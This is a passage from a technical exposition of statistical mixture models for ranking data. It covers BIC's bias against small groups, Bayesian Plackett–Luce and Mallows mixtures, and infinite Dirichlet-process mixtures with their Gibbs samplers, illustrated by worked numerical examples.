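BIC requires the same gain in log-likelihood for every added group, but a small group has few members to contribute to it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 judges share a distinct taste, and a model fitted to them gives each of their rankings 400 times the probability that the main group's model does. Adding the group raises the log-likelihood of their rankings by about 44. It also reduces the main group's share by 2 percentage points, which lowers the log-likelihood of the other 980 rankings by about 20 if the new model gives them negligible probability. The net gain of 24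 is too small, so BIC favours the model without the group, even though its members are very unlike everyone else. Thirty such judges would produce a gain of about 47, well above the required gain. Forty among 2,000 would also be enough, although they are still 2% of the judges, because the gain doubles to 48 while the required gain rises only to 38. BIC is therefore biased against groups with few members, and collecting more data gradually removes the bias.

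The right penalty is less clear for Mallows groups. A consensus ranking is not a continuous parameter, and the penalty for each added group depends heavily on whether the ranking counts as zero parameters or as n − 1.

### Bayesian mixtures that still fix K

Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, put Gamma priors on the worths and a Dirichlet prior on the shares. With flat priors, their EM algorithm is the one Gormley and Murphy used in 2006. They use the EM estimates to start a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly draws each judge's group, the waiting times, the worths and the shares. This gives a range of plausible values for each worth instead of a single estimate. Because the numbering of the groups is arbitrary, the sampler may swap groups 1 and 2 partway through a run, a problem called label switching. Averaging the draws for group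 1 would then mix the worths of both groups, so Mollica and Tardella renumber the draws after the run.

K is still fixed in each run, so they compare several criteria for choosing it. They simulated 1,000 judges ranking six items, 100 times for each setting. With one, two or three groups, BIC was right in at least 92% of datasets. With four groups, the percentages of datasets with the right number were:

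| Rankings cut short | Deviance information criterion | BIC | Infinite mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 81 | 66 | 50 |
| 55% | 76 | 57 | 50 |
| 70% | 72 | 55 | 37 |

The deviance information criterion (DIC) here is the version Mollica and Tardella recommend, and the infinite mixture is the Plackett–Luce model of Caron and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the infinite mixture, as Mollica and Tardella partly acknowledge, because the data were simulated from finite Plackett–Luce mixtures. Six items are also too few for strict identifiability with four groups, which requires at least eight (2K items for K groups), so some errors may be due to the data and not the criteria. Because all groups were the same size, the simulation does not test how well any method finds small groups.

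The criteria can disagree about a fairly large group, as they did when 435 customers ranked six features of a car. BIC was lowest for one group, and the infinite mixture also found one, but DIC was lowest for two. In the two-group fit, 71% of customers care most about design, while the other 29% give price 44% of the total worth. Mollica and Tardella checked both fits by simulating new data from them. First choices simulated from the one-group model almost never fitted it as badly as the real ones did (p < 0.0001), while the two-group model's fit was borderline (p = 0.08). This seems good evidence that the one-group model chosen by BIC leaves something out, though it doesn't prove that there are exactly two kinds of customer.

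On all the psychologists' ballots, including the incomplete ones, BIC was lowest for 5 groups and DIC for 10. Neither number of groups is safe to interpret, because five candidates are too few for strict identifiability. The ten-group model also failed when Mollica and Tardella checked it separately on ballots of each length. Voters who named one candidate evidently differed from those who ranked several, and some of the ten groups may reflect only that difference.

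The main Bayesian software for Mallows mixtures is the R package *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019). It implements the model of Vitelli and colleagues (2018) and supports six distances, incomplete rankings and paired comparisons, including comparisons that contradict one another. The sampler proposes changes to each consensus ranking and accepts or rejects them at random according to the posterior, without needing to find the single best order. The analyst again fixes K and, following Vitelli and colleagues, chooses it from a plot of the total distance between the judges' rankings and their group's consensus for each K. This total tends to fall as K grows, and the analyst looks for an "elbow" after which it falls much more slowly.

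Whether there is an elbow depends on the sizes of the groups. Imagine six groups, and suppose that judges whose group is missing from the fit are on average 20 units further from the nearest consensus than they would be from their own. If the fit includes the largest groups first, the average excess distance per judge is:

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal groups | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
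| Groups of 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4% | 12.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the first row fall steadily and stop falling abruptly at six groups. Those in the second row level off gradually, so one analyst might reasonably place the elbow at three groups and another at four, although all six groups are real. Group sizes are also typically unequal in this way under a Dirichlet process prior.

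### How the fits fail

EM climbs to a peak of the likelihood, which usually has several for a mixture. A single Plackett–Luce model has only one peak, and Hunter proves that, under a condition on the data, the update reaches it from any starting point. That result does not extend to mixtures, for which Gormley and Murphy guarantee only a maximum that is "at least local". In the extreme case where every group starts with the same worths, the E-step gives every judge the same group probabilities, the M-step gives every group the same new worths, and the groups never separate.

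The standard precaution is to run EM from many random starts, which MSmix can do in parallel, and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. If only one or two starts reach that likelihood, there may well be a higher peak that none of them found. If a fit with K + 1 groups has a lower likelihood than the fit with K, it is certainly only a local optimum, because the larger model could match the smaller one by splitting a group into two identical halves. Such failures also distort the choice of K, since BIC is only meaningful if each fit has reached its global maximum.

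Setting K too high often produces empty groups. In EM, a group that loses judges has a smaller share in the next E-step, which makes it lose more, and its share can shrink towards zero. The BIC penalty still includes all of its parameters. In a Bayesian fit, an empty group has no judges in many of the draws. In those draws, its worths or consensus ranking come from the prior alone and don't describe any judges, so it helps to count the occupied groups in each draw before interpreting any of them.

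A group's worths can also be meaningless even when it has plenty of judges. Hunter's condition for finite estimates is that, however one divides the items into two sets, some item in each set must rank above some item in the other at least once. Hunter had to remove four NASCAR drivers who finished last in every race they entered, because their estimated log-worths went to minus infinity. In a mixture, the condition applies in effect to each group's own judges, and a small group that agrees on its favourite can easily break it. Some item's worth then keeps growing or shrinking relative to the others at every iteration. A Gamma prior with a shape above 1 and a positive rate prevents this, because it adds a fraction of a pick to every item's count.

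## Infinite mixtures of Mallows models

Every method in the previous section needs the number of groups set in advance. An infinite mixture doesn't, because the sampler can put any judge in a new group during the fit. To do so, it must compute the probability of the judge's ranking under a new group, which for many models is a difficult integral. For Mallows groups, a short formula gives this probability. Meilă and Chen used it in 2010 to fit infinite mixtures with Kendall's distance, and in June 2026 Zuccato and colleagues extended the approach to other distances and to paired comparisons.

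### Joining a group or starting a new one

Gibbs sampling takes the judges in turn. It removes judge s from the current group and draws a group afresh, treating s as the last arrival in the Chinese restaurant process. The weight of each option is its seating probability multiplied by the probability of the judge's ranking R_s. Leaving out the common divisor,

- an existing group c has weight N_c × P(R_s | σ_c, θ_c), where N_c is the number of other judges in it;
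- a new group has weight ψ × P(R_s), where P(R_s) averages the ranking's probability over all the consensus rankings and precisions in the base distribution.

The first weight is much like the one in the E-step of expectation-maximization, but the sampler puts the judge in one group at random instead of dividing the judge between groups.

P(R_s) averages over n! possible consensus rankings and a continuous range of precisions. If all n! orders are equally likely to be the consensus, no item has an advantage, so every full ranking has the same average probability, 1/n!, whatever the precision.

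Suppose nine judges form a single group with consensus A, B, C and precision θ = 1 under Kendall's distance, and let ψ = 1. The normalizing constant is (1 + e^−1)(1 + e^−1 + e^−2) = 2.056. Within the group, the consensus therefore has probability 1/2.056 = 0.486, and the reverse order C, B, A has probability e^−3/2.056 = 0.0242. A new group has weight 1 × 1/3! = 1/6 = 0.167 whatever the tenth judge's ranking is.

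If the tenth judge reverses the consensus, the existing group has weight 9 × 0.0242 = 0.218, and the judge starts a new group with probability 0.167/(0.218 + 0.167) = 0.43. If the tenth judge matches the consensus, the existing group has weight 9 × 0.486 = 4.38, and the probability of a new group is only 0.167/(4.38 + 0.167) = 0.04. The full set of cases is:

| Pairs out of order | Probability under the group | Weight of the group | Weight of a new group | Probability of a new group |
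|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 4.38 | 0.167 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 1.61 | 0.167 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.59 | 0.167 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.22 | 0.167 | 0.43 |

Before we see the tenth judge's ranking, the probability that this judge starts a new group is 0.1. A ranking with one pair out of order hardly changes this, because it is almost as probable under the existing group (0.179) as under a new one (0.167). Zuccato and colleagues call their model DPM3 and write θ as α/n, so this group has α = 3 in their notation.

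Even the judge who reverses the consensus is more likely to join the group of nine than to start a new one, because a ranking of three items is weak evidence against so large a majority. If that judge does start a group, with consensus C, B, A and θ = 1, a second judge with the same ranking joins it with probability 0.56, joins the group of nine with probability 0.25 and starts a third group with probability 0.19.

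Longer rankings make the decision much sharper. With ten items and the same θ, ψ and group size, a typical member disagrees with the consensus on about 5 of the 45 pairs. A tenth judge who disagrees on 13 pairs or fewer will probably join the group, and one who disagrees on 14 or more will probably start a new one. At 20 pairs, the odds in favour of a new group are about 700 to 1.

### A separate precision for each rank

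Meilă and Chen use the generalized Mallows model, with a precision θ_j for each rank, because people often agree on their top choices and care less about the rest. A ranking's code lists the numbers s_1, s_2, … of items that the judge passed over at each stage, and the probability of the ranking is

P(R) = product over j of exp(−θ_j × s_j) / Z_j(θ_j),

where Z_j adds up exp(−θ_j × s) for s from 0 to n − j. If all the θ_j are equal, this is the ordinary Mallows model with Kendall's distance, because the s_j then add up to the number of pairs out of order.

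*(Bayesian) Statistics with Rankings* (Meilă, 2016) illustrates the code with the ranking c, a, b, d. If the consensus is a, b, c, d, the judge skips two items to choose c and skips none after that, so the code is 2, 0, 0 and the distance is 2. If the consensus is b, a, d, c, the code is 3, 1, 0 and the distance is 4.

Suppose a group ranking four items has θ_1 = 2 and θ_2 = 0.5. Its members choose the consensus favourite first 86% of the time, but choose the best remaining item next only 51% of the time. If the precision were 2 for every choice, the second figure would be 87%. Such a decline in precision appears to be common. For example, the precisions that Meilă and Chen estimated for Irish college applicants fell from the first choice to the later ones.

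The code also suits top-t rankings. If a judge names only c and then a, the consensus a, b, c, d gives s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 0, and the product has only those two factors. An alternative code counts, for each item in the consensus, how many lower-placed items have overtaken it. For the same two-item list, that code leaves the number for b uncertain, since c has overtaken b but d may or may not have. Meilă and Chen therefore use the first code, which lets a few tables summarise all the rankings in a group. The table for rank j records, for each pair of items, how often judges chose one at that rank while the other was still available.

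Their base distribution makes every consensus ranking equally likely. Its prior for the precisions has the same effect as adding data from ν imaginary judges who passed over an average of r_j items at rank j.

### The probability of a single top-t ranking

With top-t rankings, the weight of a new group is still simple. Meilă and Chen prove that a single list of t items out of n has average probability

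P(R_s) = (n − t)!/n!.

To see why, we can fix the judge's list and let the consensus run through all n! orders. Every possible combination of values of the codes s_1, …, s_t occurs for exactly (n − t)! orders. For any given precisions, the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1, so the average probability of the judge's list over the n! orders is (n − t)!/n!. Averaging over precisions doesn't change this. If a judge names 3 of 10 items, the probability is 7!/10! = 1/720, because all 720 such lists are equally likely under the base distribution.

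When a judge starts a new group, the sampler needs a consensus and precisions for it. As Meilă points out, the posterior distribution of the precisions after one ranking is the same as the prior, whatever the ranking, because the ranking had the same probability at every precision. Since one judge's ranking cannot show how closely a group agrees, the new group's precision is a random draw from the prior, and whether other judges soon join depends partly on luck. If the draw is high, only judges whose rankings nearly match the consensus will join.

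### Drawing a group's consensus ranking

After reassigning the judges, the sampler redraws each group's consensus and precisions. Meilă and Chen build the consensus one item at a time. An item's penalty is the number of times judges in the group chose something else while it was available, with each choice at rank j weighted by θ_j. The procedure draws the first item with probability proportional to exp(−penalty), removes it, recalculates the penalties and draws the next. An item that no judge in the group has named has the highest possible penalty, but the procedure can still draw it before a named one. Once every named item has a place, the remaining items follow in random order.

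Meilă and Chen state as a lemma that this procedure draws the consensus exactly from its posterior distribution. The lemma holds for one complete ranking with equal precisions, but it seems to fail for larger groups. In the previous section's example, three of the five judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. With θ = 1, the costs are 4 for A, 3 for B and 8 for C, so the procedure puts B first with probability 0.73. The correct posterior gives each of the six orders a weight of exp(−total distance to the five rankings), and it puts A first with probability 0.67. The results differ because an item's cost does not include how well the remaining items can be ordered once it is removed.

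With complete rankings and equal precisions, the procedure favours the item with the best average rank. In a large group that follows one Mallows model, ordering the items by average rank recovers the consensus, so the error should be small. The error probably matters more early in a run, when groups still mix judges with different tastes. The procedure could instead serve as a proposal that the sampler accepts or rejects according to the true posterior, which would remove the error.

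### Slice-Gibbs and Beta-Gibbs

Given the consensus, the precisions θ_j are independent and each has a single-peaked posterior density, but there is no standard way to draw from it. The first sampler, Slice-Gibbs, uses slice sampling. It picks a random height below the density at the current value of θ_j, finds an interval that covers all values where the density exceeds this height, and draws from the interval until it gets one of those values. Successive draws are correlated, so Meilă and Chen take three slice steps for each θ_j and repeat the whole update of consensus and precisions ten times before moving on.

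The second sampler, Beta-Gibbs, replaces the finite list of items with an infinite one, using the model from *Estimation and Clustering with Infinite Rankings* (Meilă and Bao, 2012). Because there is no last item, s_j can take any value from 0 upwards, and Z_j becomes 1/(1 − exp(−θ_j)). The posterior of exp(−θ_j) is then a Beta distribution, which can be sampled directly. If N_j judges in the group named at least j items and together passed over S_j items at rank j, the distribution is Beta(νr_j + S_j, ν + N_j + 1).

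More importantly, the sampler can average over the precisions when it assigns a judge to a group, instead of fixing them. Suppose nine judges passed over six items in total when making their first choices, and ν = r_1 = 1. The distribution is then Beta(7, 11), and a tenth judge in the group would choose the consensus favourite with probability 11/18 = 0.61. Slice-Gibbs would use the last precision it drew, which might be too high or too low for that judge. Averaging removes this source of noise and usually speeds up convergence.

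The approximation is worst when few items remain, because the infinite formula assigns probability to items that don't exist. Suppose two items remain and members of a group pick the better-placed one 60% of the time. The correct precision at that rank is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, but the infinite formula gives 1.25. Meilă and Chen find that the relative error is largest in small groups with little agreement, and that it grows with later ranks and vaguer priors. As a result, Beta-Gibbs overestimates the precision at later ranks and assigns judges to small groups too readily. This is a problem when estimating the number of groups, because the existence of small groups is the most doubtful.

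In *Dirichlet Process Mixtures for Generalized Mallows Models*, notes written later to accompany their released code, Chen and Meila call Beta-Gibbs exact when judges leave more than ten items unranked, and advise against ever using Slice-Gibbs. A third sampler, Exact-Beta-Gibbs, covers longer rankings. Its iterations are much slower than those of Beta-Gibbs and sometimes slower than those of Slice-Gibbs, but it should need fewer iterations than Slice-Gibbs. "Exact" seems fair for groups with reasonable agreement, but for a very loose group, with a precision of 0.05 and 11 items still available, the infinite formula gives Z_j = 20.5 instead of the correct 8.7.

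### Tests on synthetic rankings and jokes

To compare the two samplers, Meilă and Chen simulated 10 groups of 500 judges ranking 20 items, with consensus rankings that were not too easy to separate. They varied whether judges ranked all the items or only the top ten, and whether the precision was 1 throughout or fell steadily from 1.5. Each run began with the judges assigned at random to 20 groups. They measured success by the variation of information, a distance between two groupings of the same judges that is zero when the groupings are identical.

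Averaged over ten runs, Beta-Gibbs approached the true grouping much faster than Slice-Gibbs in all four conditions, including those with complete rankings, where Beta-Gibbs's approximation is least accurate. This is good evidence that the approximation does little harm in large groups that agree fairly well. Every group had 500 members, so the experiment didn't test small groups with weak agreement, where Meilă and Chen's error analysis predicts problems.

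In a second experiment, Meilă and Chen compared the infinite mixture with two methods that do not use a Dirichlet process. A kernel density estimator by Lebanon and Mao (2008) centres a small Mallows model on every observed ranking and averages them. The mean-shift method of Meilă and Bao clusters rankings with a similar kernel and estimates the kernel's width from the data. Meilă and Chen simulated three Mallows groups with θ = 1, in which judges named their top 5 of 12 items, and fitted each method to the rankings of between 100 and 10,000 judges. They calculated the likelihood of 3,000 further rankings.

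The infinite mixture outperformed both alternatives and came close to the true model. The mean-shift method occasionally recovered the groups better on the training data, but it grouped new judges poorly and was too slow for the larger samples. Repeating the experiment with 30 groups gave similar results.

Meilă and Chen describe these conditions as the most favourable for the rival methods, partly because they gave the kernel estimator the true θ as its width. That seems doubtful, because the observed rankings already have the spread of a group with θ = 1, and a kernel with θ = 1 spreads each of them out again. The simulated groups also matched the infinite mixture's assumptions, so its better performance is unsurprising.

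The comparison on real data is more informative. The Jester dataset contains people's ratings of 100 jokes, and Meilă and Chen used each person's top 5 among the 70 most frequently rated. They trained on 100, 1,000 and 3,000 people and tested on another 3,000. The infinite mixture predicted the test rankings better than the kernel estimator at every kernel width they tried, so pooling similar judges does help.

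The groups are hard to interpret. Over ten trials the mixture found between 4 and 9 of them, with precisions of only 0.03 to 0.06. At a precision of θ = 0.05, a member's favourite joke is the consensus favourite about 5% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance, and it is in the top half of the consensus about 85% of the time. Members of a group therefore share only broad leanings. The mixture can still predict well, even though the number of groups varies between trials.

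### DPM3 and other distances

The samplers of Meilă and Chen rely on the code, whose numbers add up to Kendall's distance, so they do not apply directly to other distances. DPM3 accepts any right-invariant distance, which is one that stays the same when the items are relabeled. The software uses the footrule by default and also offers the Kendall, Spearman, Cayley, Hamming and Ulam distances.

The choice of distance can change which judges look alike. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, take two rankings of five items that differ only by a swap of the first and last items. Kendall's distance between them is 7 out of a possible 10. Cayley's distance counts the swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, so it is 1 out of a possible 4. For films, Kendall's distance makes more sense, since one judge's favourite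 is the other's least favourite. For the order of genes in a genome, a single swap may well be a small change.

Right-invariance also makes the new-group step easy to compute. The sum of exp(−θ × d) over every possible consensus equals the normalizing constant Z(θ), whichever ranking a judge gives. The two cancel, so the average probability of a full ranking is again 1/n!. The weight of a new group is therefore ψ/n! for every distance DPM3 allows and every prior on the precision.

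For the footrule and Spearman distances, Z(θ) has no convenient formula. Since Z(θ) does not depend on the consensus, *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, on which DPM3 builds, approximates it by simulation on a grid of precisions before the main run, so the sampler only has to look values up.

Each iteration of DPM3 has up to three steps:

1. For each occupied group, propose a small change to the consensus and, in some iterations, to the precision. Accept or reject each proposal.
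2. For each judge in turn, draw a group using the weights described above. If the judge was alone in a group, delete that group first. If the judge starts a new one, draw its precision from the prior and its consensus from a Mallows model centred on the judge's own ranking.
3. If the data are incomplete, propose a new complete ranking for each judge that agrees with what the judge reported. Accept or reject it.

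The accept-or-reject steps are Metropolis updates, as in the BayesMallows package. To propose a new consensus, the sampler moves a randomly chosen item to a nearby place and shifts the items in between by one. Moving A to third place, for example, turns A, B, C, D into B, C, A, D. If this increases the total distance to the group's members by 2 and θ = 1, the sampler accepts it with probability e^−2 = 0.14, apart from a correction for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other. It usually accepts changes that reduce the total distance. Each update therefore moves only one item, whereas the procedure of Meilă and Chen redraws the whole consensus.

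DPM3 has one precision per group, so it cannot represent a group whose members agree about their favourites but not about the rest. Zuccato and colleagues implemented it by extending the BayesMallows package. It is slower than that package's finite Mallows mixture, and they report that the larger space of possible groupings sometimes hinders convergence.

A group can empty and later reappear under a new number, so group numbers can't be relied on to identify the same group across draws. Zuccato and colleagues therefore use the co-clustering matrix to choose one grouping of the judges after the run. To describe each group, they pool the consensus rankings and precisions that its members had across the draws. They then build a single consensus ranking by choosing the item most likely to be first, then the remaining item most likely to be first or second, and so on.

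### Partial rankings and paired comparisons

In step 3, if a judge ranked only 3 of 10 items, the sampler keeps those three in their places and proposes a random order for the other seven. It accepts the proposal with probability exp(−θ × increase in distance from the group's consensus), or with certainty if the distance falls. The other two steps then use the completed ranking as a full ranking.

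This is flexible, but it can trap a judge in the wrong group. Suppose two groups of equal size, both with θ = 1, put the same item first and order the other nine in opposite ways. A judge who reports only that item as a favourite is equally likely to belong to either group. The sampler of Meilă and Chen uses only the reported place, so it would put the judge in each group about half the time. DPM3 fills in the other nine places to suit the current group. The completed ranking typically differs from that group's order on about 4 of the 36 pairs, and from the other group's order on about 32. The odds against switching in the next iteration are then more than a trillion to one. Real groups are rarely so opposed, but starting several runs from different groupings would be sensible when judges have ranked only a few items.

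Paired comparisons work similarly. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, Zuccato and colleagues add the implied preference for A over C. The stated and implied preferences together form the transitive closure. The sampler starts from a complete ranking consistent with the closure and proposes only changes that keep it consistent.

This scheme can't handle a judge whose answers contradict each other. If the judge also prefers C to A, no ranking agrees with all three answers, so step 3 has no ranking to start from. The same happens if a judge answers one question differently on two occasions, although repeated questions are among the best evidence for telling firm preferences from noise. DPM3 usually recovered the right number of simulated groups in tests, but the tests couldn't reveal this weakness because no judge in them could be inconsistent. Zuccato and colleagues derived the simulated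 comparisons from complete rankings and the real ones from film ratings.

In real comparisons, inconsistency can be the norm. Crispino and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 46 listeners compared synthesized sounds. Each listener heard 30 pairs, drawn at random from the 66 possible pairs of 12 sounds, and said which sound in each pair better evoked human movement. Of the 46 listeners, 37 (80%) contradicted themselves at least once, so an analysis limited to consistent listeners would have excluded most of the sample.

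Crispino and colleagues keep all of them by modelling mistakes. Each judge has a hidden ranking and reverses each comparison with probability p below 0.5. If a hidden ranking conflicts with m of a judge's M answers, those answers have probability p^m × (1 − p)^(M − m). In a second version, a mistake is more likely when the two items are close together in the hidden ranking.

For the judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the rankings (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B) each conflict with one answer. With p = 0.1, each gives the judge's answers a probability of 0.081. The other three rankings conflict with two answers and each give a probability of 0.009. The first three rankings therefore fit the answers equally well. If the judge belongs to the group in the earlier example, with consensus (A, B, C) and θ = 1, the hidden ranking is (A, B, C) with probability 0.74.

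Crispino and colleagues build a mixture on this model with a fixed number of groups. Combining the model with DPM3 looks straightforward, because the sampler's first two steps use only complete rankings and would not change. The third step would consider every ranking and multiply the acceptance ratio by p/(1 − p) for each additional conflict with the judge's answers. Zuccato and colleagues do not describe such an extension.

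## Infinite mixtures of Plackett–Luce models

A Plackett–Luce group has a list of worths, which a sampler can draw directly from standard distributions, whereas it has to search all possible orders for a Mallows group's consensus ranking. Caron and colleagues used this in 2014 to fit an infinite mixture of Plackett–Luce models to the course choices of 53,757 Irish college applicants. Their model allows an unlimited number of items as well as groups, and most of its difficulty comes from the unlimited items.

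### Drawing worths from a race

In the arrival-time version of Plackett–Luce, the order of arrival is the judge's list, and the wait Z_i between arrivals i − 1 and i is exponentially distributed with rate S_i, the total worth of the items that have not yet arrived. The density of the list a_1, …, a_t together with its waits is

(w of a_1) × exp(−Z_1 S_1) × … × (w of a_t) × exp(−Z_t S_t).

Integrating over the waits gives the usual Plackett–Luce formula, so adding them doesn't change the model. It does remove the division by S_i, which had tied all the worths together. If we collect the terms for one item over all the judges, we get

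w_k^(n_k) × exp(−w_k T_k),

where n_k is the number of lists that include item k and T_k is the total waiting time during which it was still available. This has the form of a gamma density. If the prior for each worth is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the Gibbs sampler therefore alternates between two simple steps:

- draw each wait Z_i from an exponential distribution with rate S_i;
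- draw each worth w_k from a gamma distribution with shape a + n_k and rate b + T_k.

The sampler draws the waits at random, whereas expectation-maximization uses their averages. Suppose A, B and C currently have worths 3, 2 and 1, and one judge lists A and then B. The first wait has rate 6 and the second has rate 3. If the sampler draws waits of 0.1 and 0.4, A was available for 0.1 units of time, and B and C for 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. With a = b = 1, the new worths have means of 2/1.1 = 1.82 for A, 2/1.5 = 1.33 for B and 1/1.5 = 0.67 for C.

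### Items that nobody has listed yet

Irish applicants in 2000 could choose from 533 courses, and the admissions office often added more after publishing its list. To allow for unknown items, Caron and colleagues start with M items, give each item's worth a gamma prior with shape α/M and rate τ, and let M grow without limit. The parameter α governs items and is separate from ψ, which governs groups.

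In the limit, the worth of an item that appears on n_k lists has a gamma distribution with shape n_k and rate τ + T_k. Any single unlisted item has a worth of zero, but the total worth of the infinitely many unlisted items has a gamma distribution with shape α and rate τ + T, where T is the sum of all the waits. The sampler uses only this total, so it doesn't have to store an infinite list.

The prior behind this limit is a gamma process, a random collection of infinitely many items whose worths have a finite sum. Independent worths from one fixed distribution would have an infinite sum, which would leave the choice probabilities undefined. With α = τ = 1, a gamma process has on average 4.0 items with worth above 0.01, 6.3 above 0.001 and 8.6 above 0.0001. The infinitely many items below 0.0001 have a total worth of about 0.0001 on average.

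Dividing every worth by the total turns a gamma process into a Dirichlet process. If each judge names only a favourite, the items behave like tables in the Chinese restaurant process, and after L judges the next judge names a new item with probability α/(α + L). For α = 5 and 1,000 judges, this is 0.5%. Longer lists have no such simple formula, but each draw from the sampler gives the probability that the next first choice is new, which is the total worth of the unlisted items divided by the total worth of all items. The sampler also estimates α, mostly from the number of different items on the lists.

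This probability suits obscure courses better than recent ones. The rate τ + T includes every wait so far, so the model treats an unlisted course as one that all previous applicants could have chosen and passed over. A popular course that opened last month would therefore look unpopular. Caron and Teh (2012), in *Bayesian nonparametric models for ranked data*, had introduced the gamma-process model for the weekly top-20 bestseller lists of the *New York Times*, where this problem arises. They let the worths change from week to week so that new books could enter and old ones disappear.

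### Why independent groups collapse

A mixture cannot simply give each group its own independent gamma process, because the groups would then have no items in common. A gamma process labels each item with a draw from a smooth distribution, much like a random decimal number between 0 and 1, so two independent processes have no labels in common. An item with positive worth in one group would therefore have zero worth in every other.

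Any two judges who list the same item must then belong to the same group. Suppose one applicant lists arts and law, a second lists law and medicine, and a third lists medicine and nursing. The first two share law and the last two share medicine, so all three must be in the same group, although the first and third have no course in common. Everyone linked by such a chain must share a group, and a few popular courses will link nearly everyone. Caron and colleagues conclude that the mixture degenerates into a few very large groups.

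The problem comes from the unlimited set of items, not from the number of judges or ψ. If the analyst fixes a list of items in advance, every group can give every item a positive worth, and groups with independent worths cause no difficulty.

### Sharing items through Poisson counts

The remedy of Caron and colleagues is to let the groups share items but disagree about their worths. They adapt a construction by Pitt and Walker (2005), which Caron and Teh had used to link one week's bestsellers to the next. Here it links each group to a common parent:

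1. Draw a parent gamma process, in which item k has worth w_0k.
2. For each group c and item k, draw a count u_ck from a Poisson distribution with mean φ × w_0k.
3. If the count is zero, the item has no worth in that group. Otherwise, draw its worth from a gamma distribution with shape u_ck and rate τ + φ.
4. Add a fresh gamma process of items that belong only to that group, with parameter α and rate τ + φ.

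The counts are noisy observations of the parent. Given only the counts, the parent's posterior distribution is exactly the distribution in steps 3 and 4. Each group is therefore a second draw from that posterior, and on its own it is still a gamma process with the original α and τ. The hierarchical Dirichlet process is an alternative that shares all of its infinitely many items between groups, but its individual groups have no such simple distribution.

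The dependence parameter φ sets how closely the groups resemble the parent. Given the parent, an item's average worth in a group is φ/(φ + τ) times its parent worth, and the standard deviation is √(2/(φ × w_0k)) times that average. For τ = 1:

| φ | Chance that a group has an item of parent worth 0.5 | Its relative standard deviation | Chance that a group has an item of parent worth 0.005 | Its relative standard deviation |
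|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 63% | 5% | 632% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 20% | 39% | 200% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 6% | 99% | 63% |

A given φ therefore makes the groups more alike on popular items than on minor ones. In the Irish data, φ came out between 100 and 200, which Caron and colleagues attribute to courses, such as arts in Dublin or Cork, that applicants of all kinds listed. They also note that a larger φ may favour more groups. The mixture can then divide similar judges between nearly identical groups.

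### The sampler and its cost

With the counts as extra unknowns, most of the updates are again gamma or exponential draws. Let n_ck be the number of judges in group c who listed item k, T_ck the waiting time during which item k was available to those judges, T_c the sum of all their waits, and J the number of occupied groups.

- The worth of item k in group c has shape n_ck + u_ck and rate τ + φ + T_ck.
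- The total worth of the unlisted items in group c has shape α + u_c*, where u_c* is their total count, and rate τ + φ + T_c.
- The parent worth of item k has shape u_1k + … + u_Jk and rate τ + Jφ.

In the first of these updates, the count acts like extra picks. Suppose 40 judges in a group listed a course that was available for 100 units of time. From these data alone, its estimated worth would be 40/100 = 0.40. If φ = 100, τ = 1 and the count is 5, the new worth averages 45/201 = 0.22. The sampler then redraws the count given the new worth, so a count that fits the group badly does not persist. The counts and φ do not have gamma distributions, so Caron and colleagues update them with accept-or-reject steps.

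The sampler keeps an explicit share for each group and uses slice sampling so that it doesn't have to consider infinitely many groups when assigning a judge. For each judge, it draws a random threshold between zero and the share of the judge's current group. Only groups with a share above the threshold are candidates, and the sampler picks one with probability proportional to the probability of the judge's list under that group. If the threshold is 0.08, there can be at most 12 candidates, because the shares sum to 1.

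This way of opening a new group is less efficient than the one for Mallows mixtures. A Mallows sampler averages the probability of the judge's ranking over all the models that a new group might have. Here, the sampler draws the new group's worths without using the judge's ranking, then checks how well they fit it. With hundreds of courses, random worths will seldom suit an applicant's ten choices, so useful new groups probably form slowly.

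Caron and colleagues report that the number of operations per iteration is proportional to items × groups × list length × judges. With 533 courses, about 35 groups, lists of ten and 53,757 applicants, that is about 10 billion elementary operations, and they ran 20,000 iterations. Processing the items in parallel removes the number of items from the running time, leaving about 19 million operations per item. Much of the work of looping over items seems avoidable even without parallel hardware. An item's available time is the group's total waiting time minus the waits that came after a judge had picked it, so the sampler needs to visit only the items on each list.

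The infinite mixture's allowance for unseen items adds complexity without benefit when the list of items is short and fixed. In Mollica and Tardella's simulations, for instance, judges always ranked the same six items, so the allowance could not improve the results.

### What Plackett–Luce and Mallows groups can express

Caron and colleagues point out that the worths in a Plackett–Luce model can represent how strongly a group favours each item, whereas the precisions in a generalized Mallows model can represent how strongly the group's members agree at each rank.

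Suppose a group likes A, B and C equally and strongly dislikes D. Worths of 100, 100, 100 and 1 describe this well, with D coming first only 0.3% of the time. A generalized Mallows model can't, because A, B and C are equally likely first choices only if the precision for the first rank is zero, and then D also comes first 25% of the time.

If every judge picks a first item at random and then follows a shared order for the rest, the generalized Mallows model can represent their rankings with a precision of zero at the first rank and high precisions after it. A Plackett–Luce model can make all first choices equally likely only by giving every item the same worth, which makes the rest of the list random too.

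*Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) reports that a mixture of Mallows models did better than a mixture of Plackett–Luce models in its own comparison. It also cites an earlier experiment on ranking potatoes in which a single Mallows model did better. These results are a reason to try both kinds of model, but they may not hold for other kinds of judges and items.

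### WAND: grouping judges and items together

When the items are known in advance, an infinite mixture can group items as well as judges. This can help when a group of judges cannot tell some items apart, because estimating a separate worth for each of those items would only add noise. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2018), in *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND*, use a Weighted Adapted Nested Dirichlet (WAND) process to divide the judges into groups and, within each group, divide the items into tiers of equal worth.

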